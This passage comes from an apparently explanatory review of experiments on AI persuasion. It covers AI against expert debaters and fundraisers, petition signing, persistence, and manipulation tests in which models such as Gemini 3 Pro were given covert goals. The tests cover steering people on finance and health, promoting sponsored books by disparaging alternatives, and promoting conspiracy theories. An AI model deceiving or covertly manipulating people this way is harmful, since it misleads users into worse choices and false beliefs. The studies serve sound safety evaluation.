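This shows that AI's lead over the debaters depended on length and speed together, but not which of the two mattered, because the researchers changed both at once. The limits also affected how people experienced the conversation, not just how much information they received. Persuadees rated the slowed models about 12 points lower on strength of argument and on how much they had learned, and 6 or 7 points lower on how enjoyable the conversation was and how well they felt understood. Waiting a minute and a half for each short reply may have been tedious, and boredom could account for some of the lost effect.

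### Counting the claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI is more persuasive than humans because its longer, faster messages contain more factual claims. They used an automated system to count checkable claims in each conversation, then compared the averages for 13 groups of AI and human persuaders. The number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' persuasiveness (R² = 0.89). On this scale, every doubling of claims is associated with the same gain in persuasiveness, so the gain from 5 claims to 10 would equal the gain from 20 to 40.

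The relationship between the number of claims and persuasion was almost equally strong among the human groups alone and among the AI groups alone. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. After the researchers controlled for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and humans was 0.9 or 1.4 points, depending on whether they included the slowed models. Neither difference was statistically significant.

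An R² of 0.89 is high, but it describes 13 averages rather than thousands of individual conversations. Nobody randomly assigned the number of claims, and groups that made more claims also differed in who was writing, how long they wrote and how fast. The 19-model study had the same weakness.

The slowed models also fit the explanation rather badly. They still made about 12 claims per conversation, while the increase that Hackenburg and colleagues report for the coached debaters implies that the debaters made only four or five. Yet the two groups were equally persuasive, so the debaters seem to have persuaded more per claim. That could be because early claims have most of the effect, as the logarithmic scale suggests, or because the debaters chose their claims better or argued in ways that the count doesn't capture.

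The paper does not establish why claims persuade. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person, or people might take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. The models used fewer maximizers than the humans, which counts against the quiz study's suggestion that AI wins by sounding certain. The results also count against the idea that the humans lost by competing on facts. Human conversations that relied more on stories, shared values or listening were no more persuasive than those that relied on information, and AI still led them by 6.0 points.

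Whether the claims were true seems to have mattered little. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number did (R² = 0.75). The people being persuaded were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up. In the quiz, by contrast, Claude lost influence after arguing for wrong answers. The most likely reason for the difference is that quiz takers knew some advice was deceptive and sometimes already knew the right answer, whereas few people can check two dozen statistics about a UK policy while chatting.

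### Skill or output

The evidence suggests that AI outperforms experts because it writes more and faster. When limited to human length and speed, the models were only as persuasive as champion debaters who had spent weeks preparing. They were still highly skilled, with about twice the effect of the ordinary crowd workers in the first study.

How much this matters depends on how the AI is used. Someone who runs an openly artificial chatbot has no reason to slow it down, so the relevant figure is the full lead of four to six points, whether it comes from eloquence or typing speed.

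An operator who wants the system to pass as a person, however, can't use its full speed. A 300-word reply in under a second would give it away, and persuadees rated the slowed models as more human-like. The tie between slowed models and champion debaters is therefore the more relevant result for covert campaigns and impersonation fraud. That tie is not reassuring, because the human alternative is scarce and expensive. At £140 an hour, a 14-minute conversation costs about £33 in canvasser's wages alone, and each canvasser can hold only a limited number of conversations a day.

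AI's lead might keep growing as models improve if it came from skill, but the gains should slow if it comes from the volume of information, because each doubling of claims adds only a fixed amount and readers have limited patience. This forecast is based on 13 data points and concerns opinions about policy. AI also beat the canvassers at raising small donations, where the same explanation may not apply.

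### Conditions that may have held the humans back

Several features of the experiments favoured AI, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge. The most important was that the researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, which limited how much text people could send. Human persuaders also couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A real campaigner could prepare 20 detailed answers in advance and send one in a second. The debaters were as persuasive as AI at equal length and speed, so prepared text might have closed much of the gap. The experiments therefore show that AI is more persuasive than experts who must compose every message on the spot, which is a narrower finding than the paper's title suggests.

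All the conversations were written. People speak much faster than they type, so AI's advantage in output should shrink in speech, and a human voice or face might also build trust. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that earlier studies found only small gains from using video instead of text in political messages, and none from adding careful, non-judgmental listening to video conversations. Those findings are reason to doubt that speech would greatly change the result, but the studies didn't compare humans with AI.

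The persuaders were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade. A message from a friend or a doctor may carry more weight than one from a stranger, and according to the paper, AI may not outperform people whom the audience already trusts. Experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might also do better than the groups in the study.

Finally, the persuadees were volunteers, and many took part several times. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead was present in people's first sessions and held across 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined. The lead also stayed above zero when they used Lee bounds to account for uneven dropout. These checks make it unlikely that the lead arose from who took part or who left, but they don't cover people who would never agree to such a conversation.

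## Measuring action and persistence

Most of the effects described so far are changes in slider ratings made a few minutes after a conversation. These ratings don't measure what people go on to do, or how much of the change remains weeks or months later, which researchers call persistence. Persistence matters a great deal to a campaign that talks to voters in spring about an autumn election, but little to a fraudster who gets a payment during the conversation, because the victim's later regret doesn't return the money.

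### Signing a petition

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg and colleagues measured action with real petitions from British campaign groups, on subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. They ran two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 people in total. Each experiment followed the same steps:

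1. Participants rated their support for one of eight petitions and for the organisation behind it.
2. They chatted with an AI model for about seven minutes. The model either urged them to sign, without revealing that this was its aim, or discussed a neutral topic such as recycling.
3. They rated their support again and said whether they wanted to sign.
4. Those who did entered their name and email address on a petition form, agreed to receive emails from the organisation, and clicked to sign.

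Participants could give up at any point, and the researchers counted only completed signatures. The share of people who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher after a persuasive chat than after a neutral one in the first experiment, and 19.7 points higher in the second.

The reason for the larger effect in the second experiment is unclear because the researchers changed some of the models, petitions and instructions between the experiments. The new instructions probably don't explain the whole increase, because the effect also grew under an instruction used in both experiments. When the models were told to give facts about the issue, the effect on signing was about 12 points in the first experiment and 16 in the second.

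The first experiment also tested three actions that involved money:

- Participants could donate part of a bonus of between 50p and £4. A persuasive chat raised the average donation by 8p, or 4.9 percentage points of the bonus.
- They could click a screen up to 100 times to earn 3p per click for the organisation. A persuasive chat added 2.3 clicks on average, but this gain was no longer statistically significant without the child poverty petition.
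- They could redirect the money they had raised to another charity. The share who left it with the original organisation was 11.3 points higher after a persuasive chat.

The evidence is weakest for the clicking task, which was the most tedious action. That fits the suspicion that AI more easily gets people to do things that require little of them, though a few tasks in one experiment can't establish it.

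Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed earlier randomised experiments on petition signing and found that AI's effects were similar to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages. However, the earlier results varied widely, and street canvassers first have to get people to stop, whereas participants in the AI study had already agreed to take part in paid research.

The neutral control group also makes the effect of the AI's persuasion hard to isolate. People who had chatted about recycling learned about the petition only from the survey questions, while the other groups had discussed it for seven minutes and been asked directly to sign. Some of the gain may come from being asked at all, and a short written appeal could have produced that part too.

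### Whether attitude tests predict action

Attitude tests could replace tests of action if the same models and instructions performed best in both, but Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two kinds of effect. For each condition in their experiments, they calculated the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it. The correlation between these effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions in the first experiment (five models, each with three kinds of instruction) and 0.18 across the eight in the second (one for each persuasion strategy). The first analysis was exploratory, but the researchers preregistered the second, meaning that they recorded their plan for it before collecting the data.

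These correlations describe conditions, not people. They are compatible with a strong tendency for individuals who come to support a petition to sign it.

Fifteen points are few for estimating a correlation, and eight are very few. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is to convert the correlation r into a quantity z that follows a bell curve more closely:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

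For the first experiment, z is 0.05 and its standard error is 1/√12, or 0.29. Converting back from z gives a 95% interval for the correlation of about −0.47 to 0.55. The interval for the second experiment is about −0.60 to 0.79, and combining the two experiments gives about −0.37 to 0.51. These results are evidence against a strong correlation between the two effects, but a moderate one remains possible. Hackenburg and colleagues are right that they found no evidence of a correlation, but 23 conditions are too few to support their stronger statement that the effects "are uncorrelated".

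The strategies in the second experiment also differed fairly little in their effect on signing, which ranged from 16.2 to 23.7 points. With about 1,000 people per strategy, each signing rate has a standard error of up to 1.6 points, so chance could easily put strategies with similar effects in the wrong order. Overall, the strategies differed by more than chance would explain, so some did work better than others, but the experiment measured their ranking imprecisely.

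There is better evidence that attitudes and actions respond to different things. Participants rated how much they had learned from the chat. In conditions where people reported learning more, support for the petition rose more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. For signing the petition, the correlations were −0.15 and −0.16. Each experiment had few conditions, but they were enough to reveal a strong relationship with attitudes. However, learning and support were both self-reported in the same sitting. Someone who felt convinced may have given high answers to both, which would inflate the correlation with attitudes but not the one with signing.

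The instructions produced a similar pattern. In the first experiment, telling the model to give facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen instructions, but the two had almost the same effect on signing. In the second experiment, the factual strategy was among the best for attitudes and the worst for signing, at 16.2 points. Letting the model choose freely among all the other strategies worked best for signing (23.7 points), followed by helping people plan exactly when and how they would act (21.2 points) and leading them through a series of growing commitments (20.6 points).

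A tester who used the instruction that worked best in earlier attitude experiments would therefore have found an effect on signing about two-thirds as large as the best strategy's. Measuring only attitudes would have been a worse mistake, because some strategies had no significant effect on attitudes even though every strategy raised signing by at least 16 points.

This is probably because the chats mainly moved existing supporters to act, as described earlier. Someone who already agrees has little use for a new fact, but may act if asked and given an easy way to do so.

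### Raising money against professional fundraisers

Professional canvassers ask people for money, so a donation task should suit them better than arguing about policy. In the last experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from the fundraising firm AppcoUK. They chose Save the Children because the firm had raised money for it from 2016 to 2023. The canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. After a chat that typically lasted ten minutes, the people being persuaded decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

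| Comparison | Difference in donation (pp of the £1 bonus) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI against a neutral chat | 21.3 | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Canvassers against a neutral chat | 6.6 | 1.5 to 11.6 |
| AI against canvassers | 14.7 | 11.3 to 18.1 |

One percentage point of the bonus is a penny, so AI raised about 15p more per person than the canvassers did. AI persuaded more people to give (by 6.0 points), and those who gave also gave more (by 12.9 points).

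Hackenburg and colleagues describe AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 2p to 12p. Only 341 people had a neutral chat, so both comparisons with that group are imprecise. The gap of 14.7 points is more reliable because it comes from directly comparing two much larger groups.

The stakes were very low, since nobody could lose more than £1, which the researchers had provided as a bonus. AppcoUK had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each, so its canvassers usually have to persuade people to give much more, and from their own money. Some of their skill may lie in winning over people who hesitate to give that much, and a decision about £1 would hardly test it. The experiment shows that AI's lead over professionals extends from opinions to a small real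 payment, but it is poor evidence about large gifts.

The petition and donation experiments used different kinds of facts, which may explain why facts worked worst in the petition experiments but AI succeeded with them in the donation experiment. The least effective petition strategy gave facts about the issue, such as evidence of how serious it was. In the donation experiment, AI used facts about what the person's own contribution would accomplish. That was its only instruction, so the experiment doesn't show how much the instruction contributed to its success. Persuadees also rated AI higher than the canvassers for stirring emotion and helping them plan, which AI had no instruction to do, though they may have rated a convincing partner highly on everything.

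### What remains after weeks and months

Researchers measure persistence by asking participants the original questions again later, without another persuasive chat. The most durable effect comes from an experiment on conspiracy theories that used GPT-4 Turbo, a model now several generations old. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. One group then had three rounds of conversation with the model, which was given their reasons and tried to refute them. The other group talked to it about something neutral. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more in the first group.

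The table compares that experiment with later follow-ups. "Share left" is the later effect divided by the first one.

| Study | Outcome | Time to follow-up | First effect | Later effect | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory (0 to 100) | 2 months | 16.8 points | No significant change | Nearly all |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 19-model study | Policy opinions after talking to GPT-4o (0 to 100) | 1 month | Reported as a share | Reported as a share | 36% to 42% |
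| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | Average of three questions on immigration (1 to 5) | 5 weeks | 0.363 scale points | 0.206 scale points | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, expert study | Policy opinions (0 to 100) | 5 to 10 months; median 10 | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donation experiment | Share of a £1 bonus donated | Median 4.5 months | 21.3 pp | Not detectable | Unclear |

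The experiments in these rows used different models, subjects and scales, so joining their results into a single forgetting curve would be a mistake. The scale alone can make a large difference. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues found that 57% of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks when they averaged three immigration questions, but less than 40% remained when they counted the share of people who supported lower tuition fees for undocumented immigrants. Any figure for how much of an effect lasted therefore needs to be reported with the measure used.

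The effects of human persuasion also fade. Chen and colleagues showed some participants a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the tuition policy. The video's effect fell from 0.349 to 0.196 scale points, so 56% of it remained, almost exactly the same share as for the chatbot.

The conspiracy result stands out, perhaps because of its subject. Someone who learns that a favourite piece of evidence is false may rarely hear anyone defend it again, whereas people keep hearing arguments on both sides of immigration or taxation. The result is less certain than the others in one respect, because the follow-ups covered only the first of the study's two main experiments, with roughly 750 people. About 14% didn't complete the follow-up. When Costello and colleagues assumed that they had all returned to their original belief, the effect was 12.7 points, about three-quarters of the first figure.

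In September 2026, Costello and colleagues published corrected data for the study, with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. According to the description of the corrected data, belief still fell by about 20%, and the reduction remained after two months. The exact figures above come from the uncorrected 2024 manuscript.

In the longest follow-up, also from September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone whom AI or human persuaders had talked to in their expert study. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people, more than two-thirds of the original participants, rated their opinions again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points and was no longer detectable. AI's lead over them had fallen to 1.5 points.

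The researchers calculated the initial and later effects from the same conversations, using only those whose participants were surveyed again, so the drop can't be due to a change in who answered. They hadn't preregistered the follow-up, which left them freer to choose an analysis after seeing the data, but they limited this freedom by reusing the preregistered models from the original experiments and changing only the outcome. The drop is so large that the lack of preregistration casts little doubt on the conclusion that most of the effect disappeared. It casts more doubt on the claim that some of AI's effect survived, because the interval for the remaining effect comes within half a point of zero.

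People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus and chose again how much to give. Neither the earlier conversations with AI nor those with canvassers had a detectable effect. AI's lead was 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so up to about a third of the original 14.7-point lead could have remained undetected. For a fundraiser, the fading effect means a chat in spring does little for an appeal in autumn, though the charity keeps the money the chat raised at the time.

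### Persuasion or politeness

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting months are hard to explain as inattention or politeness, because by then participants have little reason to please the researchers and may not remember which side their chat partner took.

The comparison with human persuaders suggests that participants weren't merely repeating the answer they thought the study called for. People who talked to a human also heard one side of an argument in the same study, and the researchers hadn't told anyone which kind of partner they had. If participants were just giving the expected answer, those who talked to a human should have done so too, but only the AI's effect was still detectable.

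This is evidence that some of the 12.9 points were real persuasion, but it doesn't show how much. Suppose a chat moves ratings by 13 points. If all 13 are genuine and people forget most of what they heard, 2 might remain after ten months. If 9 of the 13 are politeness that vanishes within a day, and half of the 4 genuine points last, 2 will also remain. A single late follow-up can't distinguish these cases.

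An earlier follow-up can help show whether participants changed their answers out of politeness, because politeness should fade quickly while people still remember the arguments. In the clearest case, the conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues found no significant change between the end of the chat and a follow-up ten days later, so politeness probably contributed little to the effect. Some participants may have repeated their previous answer from memory to be consistent, but few are likely to remember a number on a slider after ten months.

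Measuring actions doesn't rule out the possibility that participants are just being agreeable. Giving an email address to a campaign group takes more commitment than moving a slider, but the request still comes during a study that is paying the participant. Someone might sign up to be agreeable and unsubscribe the next day. Researchers could check whether people who sign up go on to open the organisation's emails or act for it again.

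### Repeated conversations

All of these follow-ups measure what is left of an experimental persuasion attempt, while many people talk to chatbots every day. Repetition could maintain an effect that would otherwise fade, or build it up. As a simple model, suppose each conversation moves opinion by the same amount, e, and a fraction p of the existing effect survives until the next one. After many conversations the total effect approaches:

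e / (1 − p)

If each chat adds 10 points and 40% of the effect lasts from one month to the next, the total effect of monthly chats would level off at 10 / 0.6, or about 17 points. The same formula fails for daily chats. Keeping 40% over a month means keeping about 97% from one day to the next, which would give a total of more than 300 points on a 100-point scale. Later chats must therefore add less than earlier ones, but how much less is an important unknown.

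Research on partisan news illustrates how hard this is to measure. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum and colleagues had Americans read short articles from Fox News or MSNBC about legalising marijuana, in one or both of two survey rounds a week apart. Some effects of a single article or video lasted at least a week, but the study found no reliable evidence that two articles were more persuasive than one. No combination of first and second article had more than 148 readers, so the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a larger effect from two. The effect of two Fox articles could have been anything from about −5 to 6 times the effect of one.

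They calculated that a proper test would need at least 11,000 people for Fox and more for MSNBC, even if the second article had as much effect as the first. Keeping their full design would require 33,000 people for Fox. The earlier experiments they review are inconclusive. In one, a second exposure moved people further, but by less than the first, while another suggested that repetition might add nothing.

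A test with AI should be easier because conversations have larger effects. Suppose the first chat still shifts ratings by 5 points when the second takes place, and ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. If the second chat adds its full effect, researchers would need about 400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between people who had both chats and people who had only the second. Hackenburg and colleagues have recruited far more people than that in several experiments, and they name repeated conversations as a question for future work.

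*Talk2AI* (2026) contains more than 30,000 conversational turns from people who talked to AI in several waves, with measures of persuasion for each session. Researchers can use data like these to see whether opinions keep changing from one session to the next. They would have to randomly assign people to different numbers of conversations to attribute that change to repetition, because people who choose to keep talking may be those whom the AI was already persuading.

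More contact could also make people harder to persuade. In the quiz experiment described earlier, Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank from one question to the next, apparently because people learned to distrust it after it misled them. A chatbot that gives mostly good advice might instead earn trust that it could later exploit. An experiment that repeats one political argument could not detect this, so a test of whether persuasion accumulates should also vary whether the earlier conversations were helpful, misleading or openly persuasive.

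## Testing for manipulation across subjects and countries

The AI systems in most persuasion experiments argue openly for a view, whereas fraudsters and dishonest advisers hide their aims. Someone who asks for help with savings or medicines expects honest advice and doesn't know that the adviser wants a particular answer. Facts tend to win arguments about policy, but an adviser with a hidden aim may do better by playing on fear or by saying little about the best option. To test for manipulation, researchers therefore have to give the model a concealed aim, choose a subject on which a bad decision would do harm, and record how the model pursues its aim. They also have to make sure that nobody is actually harmed.

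### Early tests at Google

*Gemini* (2023) reports that Google tested its first Gemini models for persuasion and deception in one-to-one chats with people, and that the results were "mixed" overall. In 2024, Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind published dangerous-capability tests with paid participants. Some were hidden-agenda tasks, in which the model pursued an aim it hid from the participant.

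Another test, Web of Lies, used simple factual questions, such as whether Italy or Mexico had tomatoes first. The persuader argued for the right answer in half of the conversations and the wrong one in the rest. *Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) gives results for four Google models from a sample of 100 participants. The models shifted between 18% and 22% of participants towards the right answer, about as many as human persuaders (20%). Human persuaders shifted 23% towards the wrong answer, but the most successful model shifted only 9%.

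That weakness at lying is a poor guide to later models, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success at misleading quiz takers showed.

### Harmless stand-ins for harm

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues published nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). The 10,101 participants went through the same steps:

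1. They rated a policy, stated a preference between two dietary supplements, or divided a hypothetical sum, such as $1,000, between a safe fund and a risky one.
2. About a third then read flip cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted with the model for at least five exchanges.
3. In half of the chats, the researchers gave the model a covert goal and told it to use specific manipulative tactics, which they call explicit steering. In the other half, they gave it a covert goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts (non-explicit steering).
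4. Participants answered the first question again. They then decided whether to make one commitment that cost nothing, such as signing a petition or seeing a financial adviser, and one that put bonus money at stake.

The researchers invented the charities, the funds and the supplements. In the finance studies, British and American participants could stake an extra £1 or $1 on their chosen investments. They believed a replay of past market data would double, preserve or halve their stake, but no replay took place. The researchers barred people from leaving the browser window so that they wouldn't discover that the charities didn't exist. Afterwards, everyone watched a video about the deception, read an explanation and took a compulsory quiz on it.

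In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues used only hypothetical dilemmas and screened out people whose physical or mental health might make them vulnerable to distress. These precautions are necessary, but the screening also excludes some of the people a real manipulator would find easiest to exploit.

### What an odds ratio shows

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. Suppose 200 people discuss two funds with a chatbot and 200 others read cards that recommend the same fund:

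| | Switched to the recommended fund | Did not switch |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 120 | 80 |
| Cards | 80 | 120 |

The odds of switching are 120/80 = 1.5 after the chat and 80/120 = 0.67 after the cards. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25. A ratio of 1 would mean the chatbot did no better than the cards. People were one and a half times as likely to switch after the chat (60%) as after the cards (40%), not 2.25 times as likely.

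If the cards had been more convincing and 110 of their 200 readers had switched, their readers' odds of switching would have been 110/90 = 1.22. The odds ratio would have fallen to 1.23, even though the chatbot had persuaded the same number of people.

### Strong effects in finance, weak ones in health

The table gives the odds ratios from Akbulut and colleagues for all three countries together. In each cell, the first figure is for explicit steering and the second for non-explicit steering.

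| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened an existing view | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Switched sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Made a free commitment | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed bonus money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

A participant's view counted as strengthened if it moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

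The model changed beliefs more reliably than actions. After a chat about policy, more people signed a petition than after reading the cards, but the increase in donations could have been due to chance. In finance, 62% staked bonus money after a chat with explicit steering, compared with 52% after the cards, but requests for an adviser did not clearly increase. In health, neither kind of commitment clearly increased.

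The model's effect looks weakest in health partly because the health cards were so persuasive. They strengthened the views of 58% of their readers, compared with 17% for the finance cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the health cards more because they were presented as reviews from a focus group. The explicitly steered model strengthened people's views more often in health (59%) than in finance (49%). Switching sides after the chat was still more common in finance (65%) than in health (55%), although the finance cards were weaker.

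The model also seems to have performed worse in health, where participants found it less knowledgeable and more repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues think its built-in safeguards on health topics may explain this. If they are right, the weak result reflects how Google trained Gemini 3 Pro, and someone who removed the safeguards might get a stronger result.

Sabour and colleagues also concluded that people are easier to manipulate about money, this time compared with emotional dilemmas such as conflicts with other people. Their 233 participants discussed each dilemma with either a neutral assistant or one with a hidden aim. They switched to a harmful option in 61% of financial cases and 42% of emotional ones when the assistant had a hidden aim, and in 28% and 13% when it was neutral. People made more harmful choices about money with both assistants, but the hidden aim increased the odds of a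 harmful choice at least as much in emotional dilemmas, multiplying them by about 5, compared with about 4 for money. The paper's abstract gives a higher neutral figure for finance, 36%, which would lower the multiple for money to about 3.

### Differences between countries

Akbulut and colleagues found that participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. According to the detailed results table, the UK and the US differed from each other in only five of 12. Indian participants were more likely than the others to make both kinds of commitment on policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened their views.

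These tests combine people who chatted with the model and people who read the cards, so they don't show whether the AI was more or less effective in India. Suppose that in one country, 50% of card readers and 60% of those who chat with the model sign a petition. In another country, the shares are 20% and 27%. People in the first country sign far more often, but in both countries the odds of signing are about 1.5 times as high for those who chat with the model as for card readers. Customs around petitions, the value of the bonus or the choice of policies could produce such a gap between countries even if people in both were equally susceptible to AI.

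To find out whether the model's effect varies by country, researchers would have to compare the countries' odds ratios, not their overall rates. Until then, the results are a good reason not to assume that a British or American finding holds in India, but they don't show whether the risk there is higher or lower.

### More manipulation without more success

Akbulut and colleagues measured the model's propensity to manipulate by having a language model search every reply in the public policy studies for eight manipulative tactics. These included appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and "othering" (turning someone against another group). At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

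Despite this large gap, none of the four outcomes in public policy differed significantly between the two kinds of steering. Explicit steering worked better in three of the eight comparisons in finance and health, but nobody counted the tactics in those subjects, so it isn't clear whether manipulation explains the difference.

The counts are also less certain than they seem, because the language model that made them was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones. Under explicit steering, the tested model used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its replies to simulated participants, about twice the rate with real people. Testing only on simulated participants would therefore have given very different results.

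People changed their beliefs less often in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more often in those that contained othering or cast doubt on other sources of information. The appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired, but the researchers didn't randomly assign the tactics, and a model may have appealed to fear because the person was already resisting.

Sabour and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave one assistant a hidden aim and another the same kind of aim plus a list of established psychological tactics. The hidden aim alone increased harmful choices, and adding the list did not increase them further in either financial or emotional dilemmas. A developer therefore can't treat a low count of manipulative tactics as evidence that a model has little influence.

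### Selling books

Testers may also leave important tactics off their list. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of more than 5,000, using either an ordinary search page or one of five leading AI models. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored.

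| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

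The last column shows the share of the books a participant named as promoted that had actually been promoted, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias was scored as zero.

The chat format alone made little difference. The instruction to persuade added 34 percentage points. This is a fairer measure of persuasion than a comparison with cards because both groups used the same chatbot interface.

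The labels had no statistically significant effect, but the estimates are compatible with anything from no benefit to a drop of about 12 points. The comparison is also less reliable because participants with and without labels came from two experiments run a few weeks apart.

The models succeeded most often when they raised doubts about the unsponsored books or described them only briefly. Neither tactic is among the eight that Akbulut and colleagues counted. Here too, the models chose their own tactics, so the tactics may not have caused the success. Still, a search for fear, guilt and false urgency would miss a model that steers customers away from unsponsored books by saying little about them.

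Salvi and colleagues also offered participants $1 in place of their book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had created "genuine conviction". But most people in every group preferred the dollar, even though the books cost $7.40 on average. Choices that people will give up for $1 are weak evidence about how they would choose a pension or a car. The researchers also chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the others. The experiment shows that a chatbot can steer a choice without the customer noticing, but not that it can get people to accept a bad deal.

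### Promoting conspiracy theories

Convincing someone of a falsehood may be harder than selling them a good book. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. An automated check rated 91% of the theories false.

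The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The standard version of GPT-4o produced almost the same effects, because it nearly always promoted the theories when asked.

When the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate arguments, the increase in belief shrank to 4.6 points, while arguments against the theories remained about as effective. The model could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. A test that checks only for false statements would miss this too.

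The newer models differed mainly in whether they would promote a theory when told to. Belief rose by 23 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 21 with Grok 4 and 16 with Gemini 3 Pro. It fell by 14 points with GPT-5.2, because that model's safeguards usually led it to argue against the theory.

These figures compare ratings before and after the chat, with no control group that discussed a neutral topic. Costello and colleagues relied instead on similar earlier experiments, in which control groups barely changed their beliefs. They also recruited only people with ratings between 25 and 75, so the results don't show whether AI could convert a firm sceptic.

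To undo the harm to people the model had tried to convince, the researchers told them it might have lied, then had another model rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, this left their belief about 6 points lower than at the start. That is reassuring about the participants' welfare, but few victims of real deception get an immediate rebuttal from someone who has read the whole conversation.

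The experiment also suggests that people who come to believe a theory won't necessarily spread it. In the final study, participants wrote mock social media posts and said how likely they would be to share them. Chats that promoted a theory did not clearly increase the proportion of people willing to post in its favour, even with the models that had raised belief most. Chats that argued against a theory reduced that proportion by 24 percentage points.

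### From one subject to another

King concludes that success at manipulation in one subject doesn't predict success in another. The Google DeepMind studies support this for the size of the effect, although some of the variation came from the cards. The studies tested only one model, so they can't show whether models would rank the same across subjects. If they did, a developer could compare new models on a single subject and save a great deal of money. Finding out would require testing several models on the same subjects.

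For now, a strong result in one subject is good evidence that a model can pursue a hidden aim in conversation, and a developer should assume that it could do so in other subjects until tests suggest otherwise. A weak result is much less informative about other subjects. Gemini 3 Pro added little to the effect of the cards in health, but it substantially raised belief in conspiracy theories, though Google upgraded the model to version 3.1 partway through the study. A developer who argues that a model is incapable of fraud therefore needs evidence from tests of financial deception, preferably in the countries where people will use the model.

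Even a test on the right subject leaves a lot out. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their participants faced no real harm, the conversations were text only, and they did not study highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people. They say mental health, companionship and romance still need testing. Google DeepMind already uses their methods to test its models against its critical capability level for harmful manipulation, and plans to add audio, video, images and AI agents.

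Higher stakes may make most people more careful, but someone who is ill, lonely or in debt may be more willing to believe an adviser who promises relief. Experiments with invented supplements and a small bonus cannot measure how much more willing they would be.

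## Estimating the effect on a whole population

The participants in all these experiments had agreed to take part, but a campaign has to find voters and hold their attention before its chatbot can persuade anyone. Conversations that strongly affect the people who have them can therefore have almost no effect on the electorate as a whole.

### Receiving and accepting a message

Chen and colleagues build their analysis on a distinction from the political scientist John Zaller, who in 1992 divided persuasion into two steps. A person first has to receive a message, which means encountering it and paying attention. Only then can the person accept or reject it. In its simplest form:

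average shift across the population = share who receive the message × average shift among those who receive it

In a paid survey, the first factor is nearly 1. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, participants had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds, and at most 2.9% of any group failed to give a final rating.

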